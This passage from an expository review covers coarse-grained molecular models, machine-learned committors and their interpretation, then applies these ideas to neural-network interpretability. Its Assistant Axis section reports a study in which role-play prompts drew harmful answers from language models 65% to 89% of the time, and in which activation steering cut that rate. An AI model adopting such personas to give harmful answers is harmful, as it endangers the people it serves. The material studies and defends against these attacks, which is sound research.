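This can work for the heat capacity, which measures how the average energy rises with temperature. An ordinary coarse-grained model cannot predict the heat capacity because the model does not separate E from W. Venturin and Clementi trained their network on both forces and energies, and it closely matched the atomistic heat capacity after they corrected the average energy with 250 atomistic frames at each additional temperature. Much of the agreement therefore comes from the added data rather than the network's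 own predictions.

The defense removes representability problems in energy, pressure and heat capacity when W is accurate. It cannot correct the 60-degree angles in one-bead water, which depend only on the bead positions and show that the pair potential approximates W poorly. It does not solve the transferability problem either, because both W and A(R) change with the conditions. Fitting the mapped version of each new property also requires atomistic data.

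### Correct populations with the wrong rates

Even the exact W does not determine how fast the beads move. In the eigenvalue description that Kolloff and Olsson (2022) use in *Machine Learning in Molecular Dynamics Simulations of Biomolecular Systems*, W fixes the equilibrium distribution but not the time scales. For example, a system that switches between two states with a probability of 1% per step and one that switches with a probability of 10% both spend half their time in each state. The first takes about 50 steps to relax toward equilibrium and the second about 4.5.

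Coarse-graining usually speeds up motion, because removing atoms removes friction and smooths out small barriers. This speedup is partly why the models are useful. The 2023 preprint by Charron, Musil and colleagues reports that their model produced independent samples of four small proteins 30 to 500 times faster than atomistic simulation on the same hardware, even though each step took longer to compute.

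Coarse-graining may speed up a process that depends on pushing water aside much more than one that depends on rotation about a bond. Rescaling time by a single factor may therefore fail to correct the timing, and the order of events can change too. Errors in W on the barriers can further distort both.

To reproduce rates correctly, a coarse-grained model must include the right friction and, if the omitted atoms respond slowly, a memory term. Force matching and relative-entropy fitting cannot supply either, because they do not use the order in which the configurations occurred.

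## Machine-learned coordinates and the problem of explaining them

Neural networks can represent coordinates as well as energy functions. Researchers feed a network many measurements of each configuration, such as distances and angles, and train it to reduce them to one or two numbers that serve as collective variables. This removes much of the guesswork from choosing a coordinate. But the training data must contain the transitions that the coordinate is meant to help produce, and the network may have thousands of weights with no obvious physical meaning.

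### Four training goals

The coordinate a network learns depends on its training objective. An autoencoder compresses each configuration into one or two numbers and reconstructs the configuration from them, so it keeps whatever most reduces the reconstruction error. Discriminant methods fit the function that best separates configurations researchers have labeled by state. Time-lagged methods fit the function whose present value best predicts its own value a fixed time later, which favors slow motions. VAMP, the variational approach for Markov processes, extends this idea to nonreversible dynamics. A fourth approach trains the network to reproduce the committor.

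A toy molecule with two independent motions shows how much the goal matters. The variable x varies widely, with a standard deviation of 5, but loses correlation with its earlier values in about a nanosecond. The variable y, which a chemist would want to know about, stays near −1 or +1, with a standard deviation of 0.1 within each state, and flips between them about once every 1,000 nanoseconds.

| Training goal | Measure | x | y |
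|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduce configurations | Share of total variance | 96% | 4% |
| Separate the two states | Squared distance between state averages, divided by the summed variances within states | 0 | 200 |
| Find the slowest motion | Correlation with own value 10 nanoseconds later | 0.00005 | 0.97 |

A linear autoencoder with a single number in its narrow layer keeps x and discards y, which contains the only change of state. A nonlinear one could store x and the sign of y in the same number, but including y reduces the error by only 4% of the variance, so the training signal for that solution is weak. Rescaling the inputs to equal variance doesn't solve the problem. If ten of the measured distances follow the fast motion and one follows the slow motion, the single number that best reconstructs all eleven follows the fast motion and captures 91% of the variance.

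The other goals favor y here but can fail in other ways. If a side chain moves only after the molecule has crossed the barrier, its position separates the states perfectly but doesn't help predict a crossing. Roux warned that the slowest motion may have nothing to do with the reaction under study. A committor network ignores x because x doesn't affect which state the molecule reaches next, but the researcher has to define the end states first.

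*Approximating committor functions* classifies methods of training a network on the committor by the data they need. Fitting the outcomes of trajectories requires running each one until it reaches A or B. Minimizing the variational estimate of the rate requires equilibrium samples, which include few configurations near the barrier. A network can also learn from short trajectory segments by making its value at the start of each segment match the average of its values at the end. The starting points can come from any distribution.

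The treatment of the end states also matters in the variational approach. Weare and Dinner describe a comparison on two small proteins and a nine-residue peptide. One version of the training used only the two ends of each segment and ignored any visit to A or B in between. As the segments got longer, its committor flattened until it was nearly constant between the states. A version that accounted for those visits stayed accurate for every segment length tested.

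### Training, biasing and retraining

A 100-nanosecond run of the toy molecule has only about a 10% chance of containing a flip. Without one, y jitters near −1, and a time-lagged method has no slow motion to find. This makes the search circular, since the researcher needs a good coordinate to produce the transitions used to find one.

Weare and Dinner argue that this circle is less vicious than it looks, because the first variable only has to separate A from B. The usual procedure is a loop:

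1. Bias a rough variable until the system crosses a few times.
2. Train a network on the results.
3. Use the network to decide where to sample next.
4. Retrain on the enlarged data set, and repeat until the coordinate stops changing.

Michele Parrinello's group uses a version that aims the sampling at the barrier. After each round of training, they add the bias

V = −kT ln( |∇q|² + ε )

where q is the network's current committor and the small constant ε keeps the logarithm finite where q is flat. In one dimension, with constant diffusion, the slope of q is proportional to e^(F/kT). Ignoring ε, the bias therefore multiplies the equilibrium probability e^(−F/kT) by e^(2F/kT), which gives e^(F/kT). A barrier 10 kT high becomes a valley 10 kT deep, and the system spends its time where the data were scarcest.

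Short trajectory segments that together cover the region between A and B are enough, even if none contains a complete transition, because the committor equation links each segment to its neighbors. In a study of two insulin molecules separating, described by Weare and Dinner, 5-nanosecond trajectories totaling 94 microseconds gave a transition time of about 100 milliseconds, a thousand times longer than the combined data. The trajectories' starting points came from earlier umbrella sampling, so the researchers still needed variables that spanned the region between the two states.

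This dependence on the first variables is the loop's main weakness. If the initial bias forces the system over the wrong pass, the network learns the committor there, and the next bias sends more sampling to the same place. The loop can then settle on a coordinate that describes one route well and contains no information about the others. *Approximating committor functions* proposes a loop that needs only the two end states. It repeatedly discards the trajectories that have progressed least, according to the current committor, and replaces them with branches from the rest. The tests so far are on two-dimensional landscapes, where a missed route is easy to detect.

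### AIMMD

In *Machine-guided path sampling to discover mechanisms of molecular self-organization* (2023), Jung, Covino and colleagues built such a loop into transition path sampling. In their method, AIMMD (Artificial Intelligence for Molecular Mechanism Discovery), the network only influences where new trajectories start and adds no bias to the forces.

The network outputs the log-odds of reaching B, ln[q/(1−q)]. When the barrier is high, the log-odds are easier to learn than q, because q is almost a step from 0 to 1. Raising q from 0.001 to 0.01 increases the log-odds by 2.3, and raising it from 0.01 to 0.1 increases them by a similar amount, 2.4, although the first change is almost invisible on a plot of q.

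In each round, the program picks a configuration on the current path, usually one with predicted log-odds near zero, and runs the motion forward and backward from it. The chance of a new transition path is 2q(1−q), so the network's committors also predict how many attempts should succeed. The program retrains the network on all the outcomes so far only if the actual count differs from this prediction, which limits overfitting. It occasionally starts farther from q = 1/2, which gives it a chance to find other routes.

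Jung and colleagues applied the method to four kinds of process. In each case they compared the network's predictions with committors measured from configurations that were not in the training data. They also searched for a short formula that could replace the network.

| Process | Network inputs | Configurations in the test | Variables in the short formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lithium and chloride ions pairing in water | 221 | 1,000, with 500 trajectories each | Ion distance, ion size, two measures of the water around the positive ion (fitted to six salts) |
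| Methane hydrate forming | 23 | 160 | Temperature, water molecules on the cluster's surface, large cages |
| A polymer crystallizing | 36 | Number not given | Energy, orientational order |
| Two Mga2 protein helices joining in a membrane | Contacts between the helices, lipid arrangement | 548 | Two contacts |

This can save a lot of computer time. In ordinary simulations of Mga2 totaling about 3.6 milliseconds, equivalent to more than six months of computing, the helices joined but never separated. Path sampling produced nearly 4,000 separations in 20 days on a supercomputer. For lithium chloride, AIMMD generated new paths about ten times faster than standard path sampling.

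The networks also worked somewhat beyond their training data. A network trained on lithium chloride could predict committors for five other salts after its last layer alone was retrained with 1,000 new outcomes for each salt. For methane hydrate, Jung and colleagues left the paths at 280 or 285 kelvin out of the training data and found that the network still predicted the committor satisfactorily at the omitted temperature. The hydrate formula shows the same change with temperature that Arjun and colleagues had found.

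### Graph networks

AIMMD still starts from a list of measurements, but a graph neural network can start from the atoms themselves. Each atom is a node, and nearby nodes exchange numbers that depend on the atoms' types and relative positions. After several rounds, the network combines the results from all the atoms into a single output. Rotating the molecule or swapping two identical atoms doesn't change that output. Zhang, Bonati and colleagues (2024), in *Descriptors-free Collective Variables From Geometric Graph Neural Networks*, stress the symmetry under swaps, which matters for table salt in water, for example, because any of thousands of identical water molecules can bridge the two ions.

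Contreras Arredondo, Tang and colleagues trained such a network on the committor in *From Atoms to Dynamics* (2025), using the same design for four systems. They used the coordinates of the heavy atoms for alanine dipeptide, and those of only the 20 central carbons for the protein Trp-cage. The table compares their rates, per picosecond, with published values.

| System | Graph network | Reference |
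|---|---|---|
| Alanine dipeptide in vacuum | 3.9 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ |
| A chain of three alanines | 5.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.6 × 10⁻⁵ |
| A ring-forming (Diels–Alder) reaction | 4.4 × 10⁻³ | 1.0 × 10⁻³ |
| Trp-cage folding in water | 4.7 × 10⁻⁷ | 2.5 to 8.3 × 10⁻⁷ |

Contreras Arredondo and colleagues describe these rates as consistent with earlier work. The first three are higher than the reference values by factors of 1.5 to 4.3. An imperfect committor is expected to make the rates too high, although some of the difference may come from the reference values themselves. The Trp-cage rate falls within the published range, but there was no independent committor to compare with.

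The researchers no longer needed a list of measurements, but they still had to make other choices. Contreras Arredondo and colleagues acknowledge that the result depends to some extent on the variables they biased to generate the training data. The Trp-cage network also received no information about side chains or water. Weare and Dinner report that in 2026 Lichtinger and Covino combined graph networks with path sampling to study how drug-like molecules bind to proteins, so that the sampling no longer depends on a biased variable. Weare and Dinner list the memory and running time that graph networks need as practical limits, and they consider how to interpret these networks an open question.

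### Which inputs matter

A network that predicts the committor can supply paths and rates, but it doesn't explain the reaction if nobody can say how it arrives at its predictions. Researchers then have to explain a complicated network instead of a complicated molecule. The simplest approach is to change the network's inputs and see how much its output or accuracy changes.

Contreras Arredondo and colleagues measured how sensitive their committor is to the position of each atom. In the ring-forming reaction, the four atoms that form the two new bonds stood out, as they should. For alanine dipeptide, the four atoms that define φ scored highest, and the researchers concluded that ψ is also relevant. However, φ and ψ share three of their four atoms, so per-atom scores can't cleanly separate the two angles. Earlier committor tests on this transition in vacuum found that the angle θ matters and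 ψ hardly does.

For retinal, Töpfer and colleagues instead replaced one input at a time with random values and measured how much worse the network's predictions became. The four highest-scoring inputs were the dihedral angles that offer four ways to define the twist about the reacting double bond. The two angles that describe how the bond's carbons bend out of plane scored low, even though that bending is part of the reaction and Ghysbrecht and colleagues had needed those angles to get good rates. The bend is zero in the reactant, transition state and product, so it is a poor guide to progress, and the network can also reconstruct it from the four twist angles. A low score therefore means only that this network can predict the committor without that input, and the motion can still be important to the reaction.

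### LIME and SHAP

Two general-purpose methods, LIME and SHAP, explain individual predictions. LIME makes many slightly altered copies of a configuration, runs the network on each, and fits a linear formula to the outputs, giving the closest copies the most weight. The coefficients show which inputs most affect the output near that configuration.

SHAP uses a rule from game theory to divide a prediction among the inputs. Suppose the predicted committor is 0.5 with neither of two inputs available, 0.6 with only the first, 0.5 with only the second, and 0.9 with both. The first input adds 0.1 on its own and 0.4 once the second is available, so its share is the average, 0.25. The second adds 0 on its own and 0.3 once the first is available, so its share is 0.15. The shares add up to 0.4, the change from 0.5 to 0.9. With 90 inputs there are about 10²⁷ combinations, so programs estimate the shares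 from a sample of them.

Mori and colleagues report that both methods were applied to the network from the vacuum study of alanine dipeptide's 45 dihedral angles. φ contributed most to the prediction near either end state, while θ contributed most near the transition state. This fits the map of φ and θ, where the transition states lie along a tilted line that the molecule can cross by changing θ. A single set of coefficients for the whole reaction would not show this shift from φ to θ.

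The same study fitted a linear formula to the network's 90 inputs, the sines and cosines of the angles. The linear formula's committor histogram at the predicted transition state had a clear peak at 1/2, as the deep network's did. A linear fit therefore passes the standard test for this molecule, and the deep network mainly adds detail about how the roles of the angles change during the transition.

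Networks with quite different structures can predict almost equally well. Mori and colleagues describe ten automated searches for the best network design for alanine dipeptide, in vacuum and again in water. The searches ended with different numbers of layers and nodes. One of the networks for water overfitted slightly, but its error on new data was only marginally larger than the others'. An explanation of how one network works therefore may not explain the molecule. Contributions that stay the same across all ten are better evidence about the molecule.

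### What SHAP found for table salt

*Deep learning of committor for ion dissociation* (Okada, Okada and colleagues, 2026) is the table-salt study in which 1,296 descriptors of the surrounding water gave a good average fit but a broad histogram. It measured committors for 7,600 configurations, using 100 trajectories for each. On the test set, the network explained 77% of the variation, with a typical error of 0.128. The shooting error with 100 trajectories is at most 0.05, so most of the network's error does not come from the limited number of trajectories.

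SHAP scores were highest for descriptors of the oxygen atoms around the sodium ion, followed by descriptors that involve both ions and the water between them. As the ions separate, more oxygen gathers around the sodium, while the amount of water shared by both ions first rises and then falls. This fits earlier findings, and the leading descriptor closely resembles one in the formula that Jung and colleagues had found by a different method. But the exact ranking of the top five descriptors of the oxygen around sodium means little, because they overlap heavily and have similar scores, from 0.013 to 0.018.

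Ballard and Dellago had found that the committor histogram sharpened as they fixed the positions of water molecules farther out, up to the third layer around the ions, but SHAP assigned little importance to descriptors of the distant water. Okada and colleagues suggest that the first layer already reflects what the outer layers do. Alternatively, the network may never have learned the effect of the outer layers, which could account for part of its remaining error. SHAP cannot determine which explanation is correct, because it explains the network's predictions whether they are right or wrong.

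Earlier work had also suggested separate routes in which zero, one or two water molecules bridge the ions, with transition states at ion separations of about 4.2, 3.9 and 3.6 ångströms. The two leading descriptors vary smoothly and do not separate these water counts, so a map drawn with them does not show the routes. An analysis can rank its inputs correctly and still fail to reveal the mechanism if the inputs are of the wrong kind.

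### From a network to a formula

Researchers can also replace a network with a formula short enough to read, instead of scoring its inputs. A sparse linear fit adds up a few physical variables, each multiplied by a coefficient, and forces the coefficients of the rest to zero. Weare and Dinner describe its use on a voltage sensor, a protein domain that moves one of its helices when the voltage across a cell membrane changes. From 415 microseconds of trajectories, the researchers computed committors for millions of configurations and fitted them with nine variables. The fit suggested that the helix's sliding, its rotation and the movement of its charged side chains are only loosely coupled.

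Symbolic regression searches over the form of the formula as well as its coefficients. A genetic algorithm looks for expressions that fit well and penalizes length, which gives a list of formulas that trade accuracy against simplicity. For retinal, Töpfer and colleagues found that one of the best short formulas uses two of the four twist angles, here called ω₁ and ω₂:

ln[ q/(1−q) ] = −5.76 (cos ω₁ + cos ω₂)

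When both angles are 90 degrees, the right side is zero and q = 0.5. At 100 degrees, q is 0.88, so the transition region is narrow.

They had measured committors for 442 configurations from a separate run, using 200 two-way shots from each. Their first neural network was highly accurate for committors between 0.02 and 0.98. The two-angle formula put the transition state in the right place but predicted a straight route from reactant to product. Only a longer formula, which multiplies a combination of three cosines by a term containing the fourth, matched the network's accuracy and reproduced the S-shaped route.

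The longer formula reduced the fitting error by only about 8%. A researcher who looked only at that number might well have preferred the shorter formula and concluded that the molecule twists in one smooth motion. Töpfer and colleagues therefore warn that the fitting error does not reliably show whether a formula captures the mechanism. The warning also applies to any automatic rule that stops adding terms when the improvement becomes small.

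Jung and colleagues found that a single formula for six salts was accurate for all of them, and that a formula for lithium chloride alone was even more accurate. For the Mga2 helices, several formulas had similar accuracy and length, and they chose the one with a clear interpretation, in which the helices can first touch near either end. They then grouped the sampled paths and found two clusters that matched these two routes. The clusters are useful support for the interpretation but not fully independent of the formula, because the researchers measured the similarity of the paths using the same two contacts that appear in it.

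### The limit of the candidate library

Weare and Dinner object that sparse fits, attribution scores and symbolic regression can only find variables already in the library of candidates, and that people still have to turn those variables into a mechanism. For alanine dipeptide in water, Ma and Dinner's search found the torque from the solvent only because someone had put it in the library. Accurate predictions don't show that the library is complete. The two contacts in the Mga2 formula predict the committor without any information about the lipids, and Jung and colleagues infer that the contacts carry that information implicitly.

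Weare and Dinner suggest looking for new variables by applying sparse autoencoders to networks trained on molecular motion. A sparse autoencoder rewrites a trained network's internal activity as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary. Researchers have recently used this method on networks that predict protein structure and binding. In a network trained on molecular motion, a feature that switches on only near the transition state, for example, might correspond to an arrangement of atoms that nobody had thought to measure.

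A second suggestion is the average gradient outer product:

G = average of ∇q · ∇qᵀ

The leading eigenvectors of this matrix are the combinations of inputs to which the committor responds most strongly. For instance, if q depends only on the sum of two distances, G has a single nonzero eigenvalue, and its eigenvector gives the two distances equal weight. The method finds the sum without anyone having to propose it in advance. Researchers have used this method on a network that forecasts the ocean and atmosphere.

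Both proposals would make the library less restrictive without removing the limit. A sparse autoencoder can find only what the network computes, and a network that received just the central carbons of Trp-cage cannot compute anything about a particular water molecule. Researchers also train sparse autoencoders to reproduce the network's activity, so an autoencoder could capture a large irrelevant signal, like x in the toy molecule, and miss a small but decisive one, like y. Finally, a new feature has no name, so someone has to look at the configurations that activate it and guess what they have in common. Weare and Dinner acknowledge the same problem for the eigenvectors of G.

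### Where the regress can stop

Explaining a network with a second network, and the second with a third, could go on indefinitely, but it can stop once the explanation no longer depends on any network being right. Jung and colleagues fit their formulas directly to the recorded outcomes of trajectories. They use the network to help choose where the trajectories start and which inputs to try, but anyone can test the finished formula by launching new trajectories and counting how many reach B. If a short formula passes, the network that led to it doesn't need to be explained.

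A genetic algorithm tries many formulas, and some will fit the available outcomes by luck, so the chosen formula has to be tested on configurations that were not used in the search. These configurations should also cover a range of committor values, because the two shorter formulas in the retinal study would have looked fine in a test confined to q = 1/2. If there may be several routes, some of the test configurations should come from runs that started differently.

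Even a formula that passes may contain variables that only correlate with the real causes, like the distances that can replace φ and θ in alanine dipeptide. More tests under the same conditions may never distinguish these variables from the causes, but an intervention can. Jung and colleagues suggest changing the temperature or the chemical composition and checking whether the mechanism predicts the effect. Their network passed a modest version of this test when it succeeded at hydrate temperatures left out of its training.

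Retinal allows a sharper test. Töpfer and colleagues attribute the S-shaped route to inertia, because one of the twist angles moves only heavy atoms while another moves a light hydrogen. In a classical simulation, changing an atom's mass doesn't change the equilibrium probability of any configuration, so the free-energy surface stays the same. Making the hydrogen heavier should therefore straighten the route if their explanation is right. If it doesn't, the explanation based on mass is wrong, though the formula may still predict committors for the original molecule.

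Experiments can provide similar evidence. The voltage sensor's free energy had three intermediate valleys along the committor, but only two states along the electric charge that moves. This accounts for the puzzling earlier finding that fluorescence showed intermediates that electrical recordings did not. Weare and Dinner also report that one learned-committor method produced a pathway for the activation of a nerve receptor that an independent experiment later supported. Explaining a known finding is weaker evidence than predicting a new one, because researchers can keep adjusting an analysis until it fits what they already know.

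Some transitions may have no short formula that reproduces the committor, because it might depend on dozens of variables in complicated ways, or each of many routes might need its own formula. Researchers could still use the network to generate paths and estimate rates, and check both against direct simulation. They would then have a reliable forecast of what the molecule will do, and could treat the attribution scores as hypotheses to test.

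## Whether a few coordinates can summarize a neural network's computation

A neural network, like a molecular simulation, produces far more changing numbers than anyone can follow, so some researchers have tried to summarize networks with methods from physics. In a network, these numbers are activations, the values its units compute from an input. The weights, which set how strongly one unit affects another, stay fixed after training. A feature is a pattern in the activations that may stand for something, such as the topic of a sentence. In *Position*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) define a feature as a subspace of the space of a layer's activations, in the simplest case a single direction. Showing that a feature means anything to people requires separate evidence.

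If h is the list of activations in one layer and v is a direction of length 1, the projection

s = h · v

reduces thousands of numbers to one. It is a collective variable for a network.

### Matching the parts

A language model writes a response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The model computes a probability for every possible next token, and a program picks one at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. The text so far determines all the activations, so it can serve as the configuration. The table also includes training, in which the weights change.

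| Molecule | Language model writing a response | Network in training |
|---|---|---|
| Configuration | Text so far, with the activations it produces | All the weights |
| Dynamics | Picking and adding the next token | Updating the weights |
| End states | Outcomes, such as refusing or complying | Usually not defined |
| Collective variable | Projection of the activations onto a direction | Projection of the weights onto a direction |

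The committor also has a counterpart in language models, the prefix value function, which is the probability that a partial response will end in a specified outcome. Like the committor, it stays constant on average from one step to the next, where each step adds a token. A researcher can estimate it by generating many continuations of the same partial response and calculating the fraction that end in that outcome. With 1,000 continuations, the standard error is at most 0.016.

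### Where the comparison breaks down

A language model has no equilibrium distribution of its own. Its text only gets longer, so it never returns to an earlier state, and how often each activation pattern occurs depends on the prompts. Suppose a coordinate s separates refusals from other responses, and 1% of everyday conversations lead to a refusal. On a plot of −ln P(s), refusals lie 4.6 units above the other responses. If half the prompts in a safety test lead to refusals, the two lie at the same height, although the network hasn't changed. So while the plot looks like a free-energy surface, its valleys and barriers partly reflect the choice of prompts.

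A neural network is also not guaranteed to have a separation of time scales. A one-variable equation works for a molecule when everything else relaxes quickly enough for its details to average out. But most language models can draw directly on any earlier token in their context, and a detail from thousands of tokens ago may determine the next word. The research proposal *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (Greenspan, Berman and colleagues, 2026) points out that language models track slowly changing things such as the topic, the speaker and the emotional tone. These are reasonable candidates for slow variables, but nobody has shown that the rest of the computation averages out around them.

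Proteins have simple folding landscapes because evolution selected sequences with little frustration. Training selects weights that predict text well, and there is no known reason this should also make the network's computation easy to describe with a few numbers.

Networks are much easier to study than molecules in one respect, because a researcher can rerun a network on the same input and get the same activations, apart from rounding errors, or change one activation and see exactly what follows. The program is itself the system under study, so there is no force field to get wrong. Joshi and colleagues explain what prediction and intervention can each show. If a direction in a layer's activations predicts refusals, then that layer contains information about refusal. If changing the activations along that direction changes how often the model refuses, then those activations affect refusal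 under the conditions tested. Neither result shows that the direction is the only mechanism of refusal, or that it will work the same way on new kinds of prompt.

### Selecting neurons by mapping entropy

The most direct transfer from molecular simulation is a method for choosing which neurons to keep. Mele, Castagna and colleagues (2026), in *Coarse-Graining Hidden Representations*, used mapping entropy, a quantity that researchers had developed for choosing which atoms of a biomolecule to keep in a coarse-grained model. They record only whether each neuron's activation is positive or negative, and count how often each pattern of signs occurs. They then keep some of the neurons, which merges all the patterns that differ only in the others, and divide each merged group's probability evenly among its members. The mapping entropy measures how far the result is from the original:

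S = Σ p · ln( p / p̄ )

Here p is a pattern's original probability and p̄ is its probability after the even division. The best selection of a given size has the lowest S.

For example, suppose two neurons produce the patterns (+,+) and (+,−) 40% of the time each, and (−,+) and (−,−) 10% of the time each. Keeping only the first neuron gives S = 0, because the merged patterns were already equally common. Keeping only the second assigns every pattern a probability of 25% and gives S = 0.19, so the method keeps the first neuron.

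In this example, the method would discard the second neuron even if that neuron determined the network's answer, because the method assigns no penalty to merging equally common patterns. For a molecule at equilibrium, equally probable configurations have the same energy, so their frequencies have a physical meaning, but the frequencies of a network's patterns come from the data set.

Mele and colleagues first tested the method on "student" networks that imitate a smaller "teacher" network. If each student neuron is an exact copy of a teacher neuron, the ideal selection contains one copy of each teacher neuron. The method found this selection without access to the teacher, keeping 2 of 10 neurons in one case and 5 of 25 in another.

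The method had more trouble with students that had learned by training. Their neurons matched the teacher's almost perfectly, with an overlap of about 0.999, but the method had to keep 4 neurons in the first case and 15 in the second before its selection covered the teacher's neurons evenly. When it could keep only two, it chose two copies of the same teacher neuron and missed the other, because tiny differences between the copies made them look like separate information.

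In a second test, a network with 30 hidden neurons learned to distinguish two kinds of random pattern. Half of its neurons responded to a small part of the input and the other half to a wave across all of it. Either half could do the task alone. Late in training, selections of ten or more neurons came almost entirely from the wave group. Such a selection is a fair summary of one way the network solves the task but omits the other, much as a coordinate can describe one folding route and miss a parallel one.

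Mele and colleagues then removed the unselected neurons, readjusted the output threshold and measured accuracy. With 8 or 12 neurons left, the selected sets were more accurate than most random sets of the same size. With 22 left, there was almost no difference. A network that distinguishes handwritten 1s from 7s gave similar results. This is encouraging for a method that selects neurons without using the correct answers, but random selection is a weak baseline. Mele and colleagues leave for future work both comparisons with standard pruning methods and tests on transformers, the type of network behind most language models.

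### One direction for a model's persona

Language models can play many characters, but their developers train them to act as a helpful assistant by default. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for a direction that measures how close a model is to this default. They instructed each of three open models, with 27 to 70 billion parameters, to play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and collected 1,200 responses per role. They then averaged the activations over the responses that fit each role, which gave one or two points per role.

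Depending on the model, 4 to 19 principal components accounted for 70% of the variation among these points. The first component was nearly the same in all three models, with the default assistant near one end and fantastical characters at the other. Lu and colleagues defined the Assistant Axis as the default assistant's average activation minus the average activation across the roles.

The axis affects behavior as well as describing it. Lu and colleagues tested two of the models on prompts that use a role to draw out harmful answers. Whenever the projection fell below a typical value for the assistant, they raised it to that value. This cut the rate of harmful responses by nearly 60% without reducing overall scores on four tests of ability. They chose the best of many settings using these same prompts and tests, so the figure may be somewhat optimistic. Without the intervention, the prompts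 worked 65% to 89% of the time across the three models, so at least a quarter of them would still work with it.

The axis predicts individual cases less well. Lu and colleagues started 2,750 conversations, each with an instruction to play a role and an unrelated question, and measured the projection of the model's reply onto the axis. They then followed each conversation with 440 different harmful requests. The correlation between the projection and the rate of harmful responses had a magnitude of 0.39 to 0.52, so the axis accounts for about 15% to 27% of the variation in that rate. Replies near the assistant end rarely led to harmful responses, while replies far from it sometimes did and sometimes didn't. For example, the roles of angel and demon are about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gives more harmful answers.

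The same problem arises with table salt in water, where configurations with the same distance between the ions can have very different committors. A researcher could run a version of the histogram test on the same data by taking conversations with nearly the same projection and plotting their rates of harmful responses. The examples of the angel and the demon suggest that the histogram would be wide.

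The axis doesn't behave like a slow variable either. The user's latest message accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in the next reply's position on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far that position had moved since the previous reply. Lu and colleagues conclude that the position depends mainly on the latest message rather than on the previous position. That makes the axis useful for monitoring a conversation, but the axis alone may predict poorly where the conversation will go next.

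### Simplified models on unfamiliar inputs

A summary can reproduce a network's behavior on familiar inputs and still fail on new ones. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues, 2023) demonstrated this with small transformers trained to close brackets correctly. The brackets came in 20 types and were nested up to 10 deep. To close a bracket, the network has to find the most recent one still open. It does this through attention, the part of a transformer that selects which earlier tokens to use.

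Friedman and colleagues simplified the activations that control attention by keeping only their leading components, much like principal component analysis. With four dimensions, the simplified network made nearly the same predictions as the original on bracket patterns from training. On new patterns, the original was still almost always right, but the simplified network often disagreed with it. Even with eight dimensions, it failed on some sequences nested 11 or 12 deep that the original handled correctly. The leading components captured coarse information, such as whether the depth was odd or even, but lost finer distinctions that the network needed for unfamiliar patterns.

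A simplification can also make a network look better than it is. When Friedman and colleagues forced the network to attend to only one earlier token at a time, the simplified version matched the original on everything except the deepest nesting, where it did slightly better. A researcher who studied only this version would overestimate how well the original handles deep nesting.

Friedman and colleagues found a similar gap in transformers trained to predict Java code. When they simplified one attention unit at a time, the simplified networks agreed with the originals less often on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java. In the worst case, where the task was to repeat a name from earlier in the code, agreement was 75% on Java and as low as 61% on an unfamiliar language.

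These networks were small, but the cause is not specific to small networks. A network's leading principal components depend on the chosen inputs and, like a molecule's, can leave out something that varies little but is essential. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) describes a network that had learned one easy feature and one hard one. Keeping two principal components preserved the easy feature perfectly, but accuracy on the hard one stayed at chance with fewer than four.

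Coarse-grained force fields have a similar transferability problem, and part of the remedy in both cases is to test the summary under conditions that differ from those used to build it. For the Assistant Axis, this would mean testing on roles, languages and tasks unlike those in the original list. Lu and colleagues made a good start by testing it on simulated conversations about coding, writing, therapy and philosophy. They acknowledge that their list of roles is probably incomplete and that none of the models they used was a frontier model.

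### Random walks in training

Researchers have also used principal components to visualize how a network's weights change during training. The first two components often account for most of the variation, which seems to show that training follows a simple path through a space of millions of dimensions.

Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, showed that this is weak evidence. They proved that for a long random walk in very many dimensions, component number k contains a fraction

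6 / (π²k²)

of the variation. This matches Hess's result for random diffusion: the curves are smooth and two components contain most of the variation, although the walk has no preferred direction.

They then compared this with the training of ResNet-50, an image classifier with about 25 million parameters. The principal components of its training path resembled those of a random walk, except that the first was larger, especially near the end of training. This suggests that the weights drift steadily in one direction while otherwise moving much like a random walk. The smooth curves and the large share of variation in two components are not evidence of any structure beyond this drift.

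This objection applies to successive points along one path, so it doesn't apply directly to the Assistant Axis, because Lu and colleagues calculated their components from separate roles. Their interventions are also much stronger evidence than the share of variation explained, since a direction that arose by chance would be unlikely to reduce harmful responses so much.

### Neurons as candidate variables

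A researcher who wants a short summary must first choose the variables to build it from. Many researchers gave up on individual neurons, the obvious choice, because a single neuron often responds to unrelated things. The usual explanation was superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by letting the features overlap. Researchers therefore trained sparse autoencoders to separate the features.

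Several findings from 2026 suggest that neurons are better variables than most researchers had thought. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons describe a model's activity as sparsely as the features from sparse autoencoders do. In October, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had misread the original evidence for superposition. One neuron in an image model, for example, responded to both cats and cars. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarizes an MIT Technology Review article, Cammarata found that it was responding to a V shape common to both.

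In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, an Anthropic study, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined both what activates each neuron in a language model and what the neuron adds to the model's output. A neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. Facts were spread over many neurons, but the neurons involved in a fact generally represented concepts related to it.

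Some researchers don't accept the broader conclusion. According to *Media Monitor*, Chris Potts of Stanford University considers Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center says researchers understand less than 0.01% of the workings of top models.

Even if Cammarata is right, variables can be readable without being few. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) kept only the 320 most active of 4,096 neurons in each layer of one model, and its prediction error rose by just 2.9%, according to *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026). But 320 numbers per layer is still a long description, and the set of neurons can change with every token. inneratom-ai measured how many neurons had to be kept on each token in 23 open models for the same rise in error. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from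 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose about twentyfold, so a complete account of what the models do gets longer as they grow.

### One behavior or the whole computation

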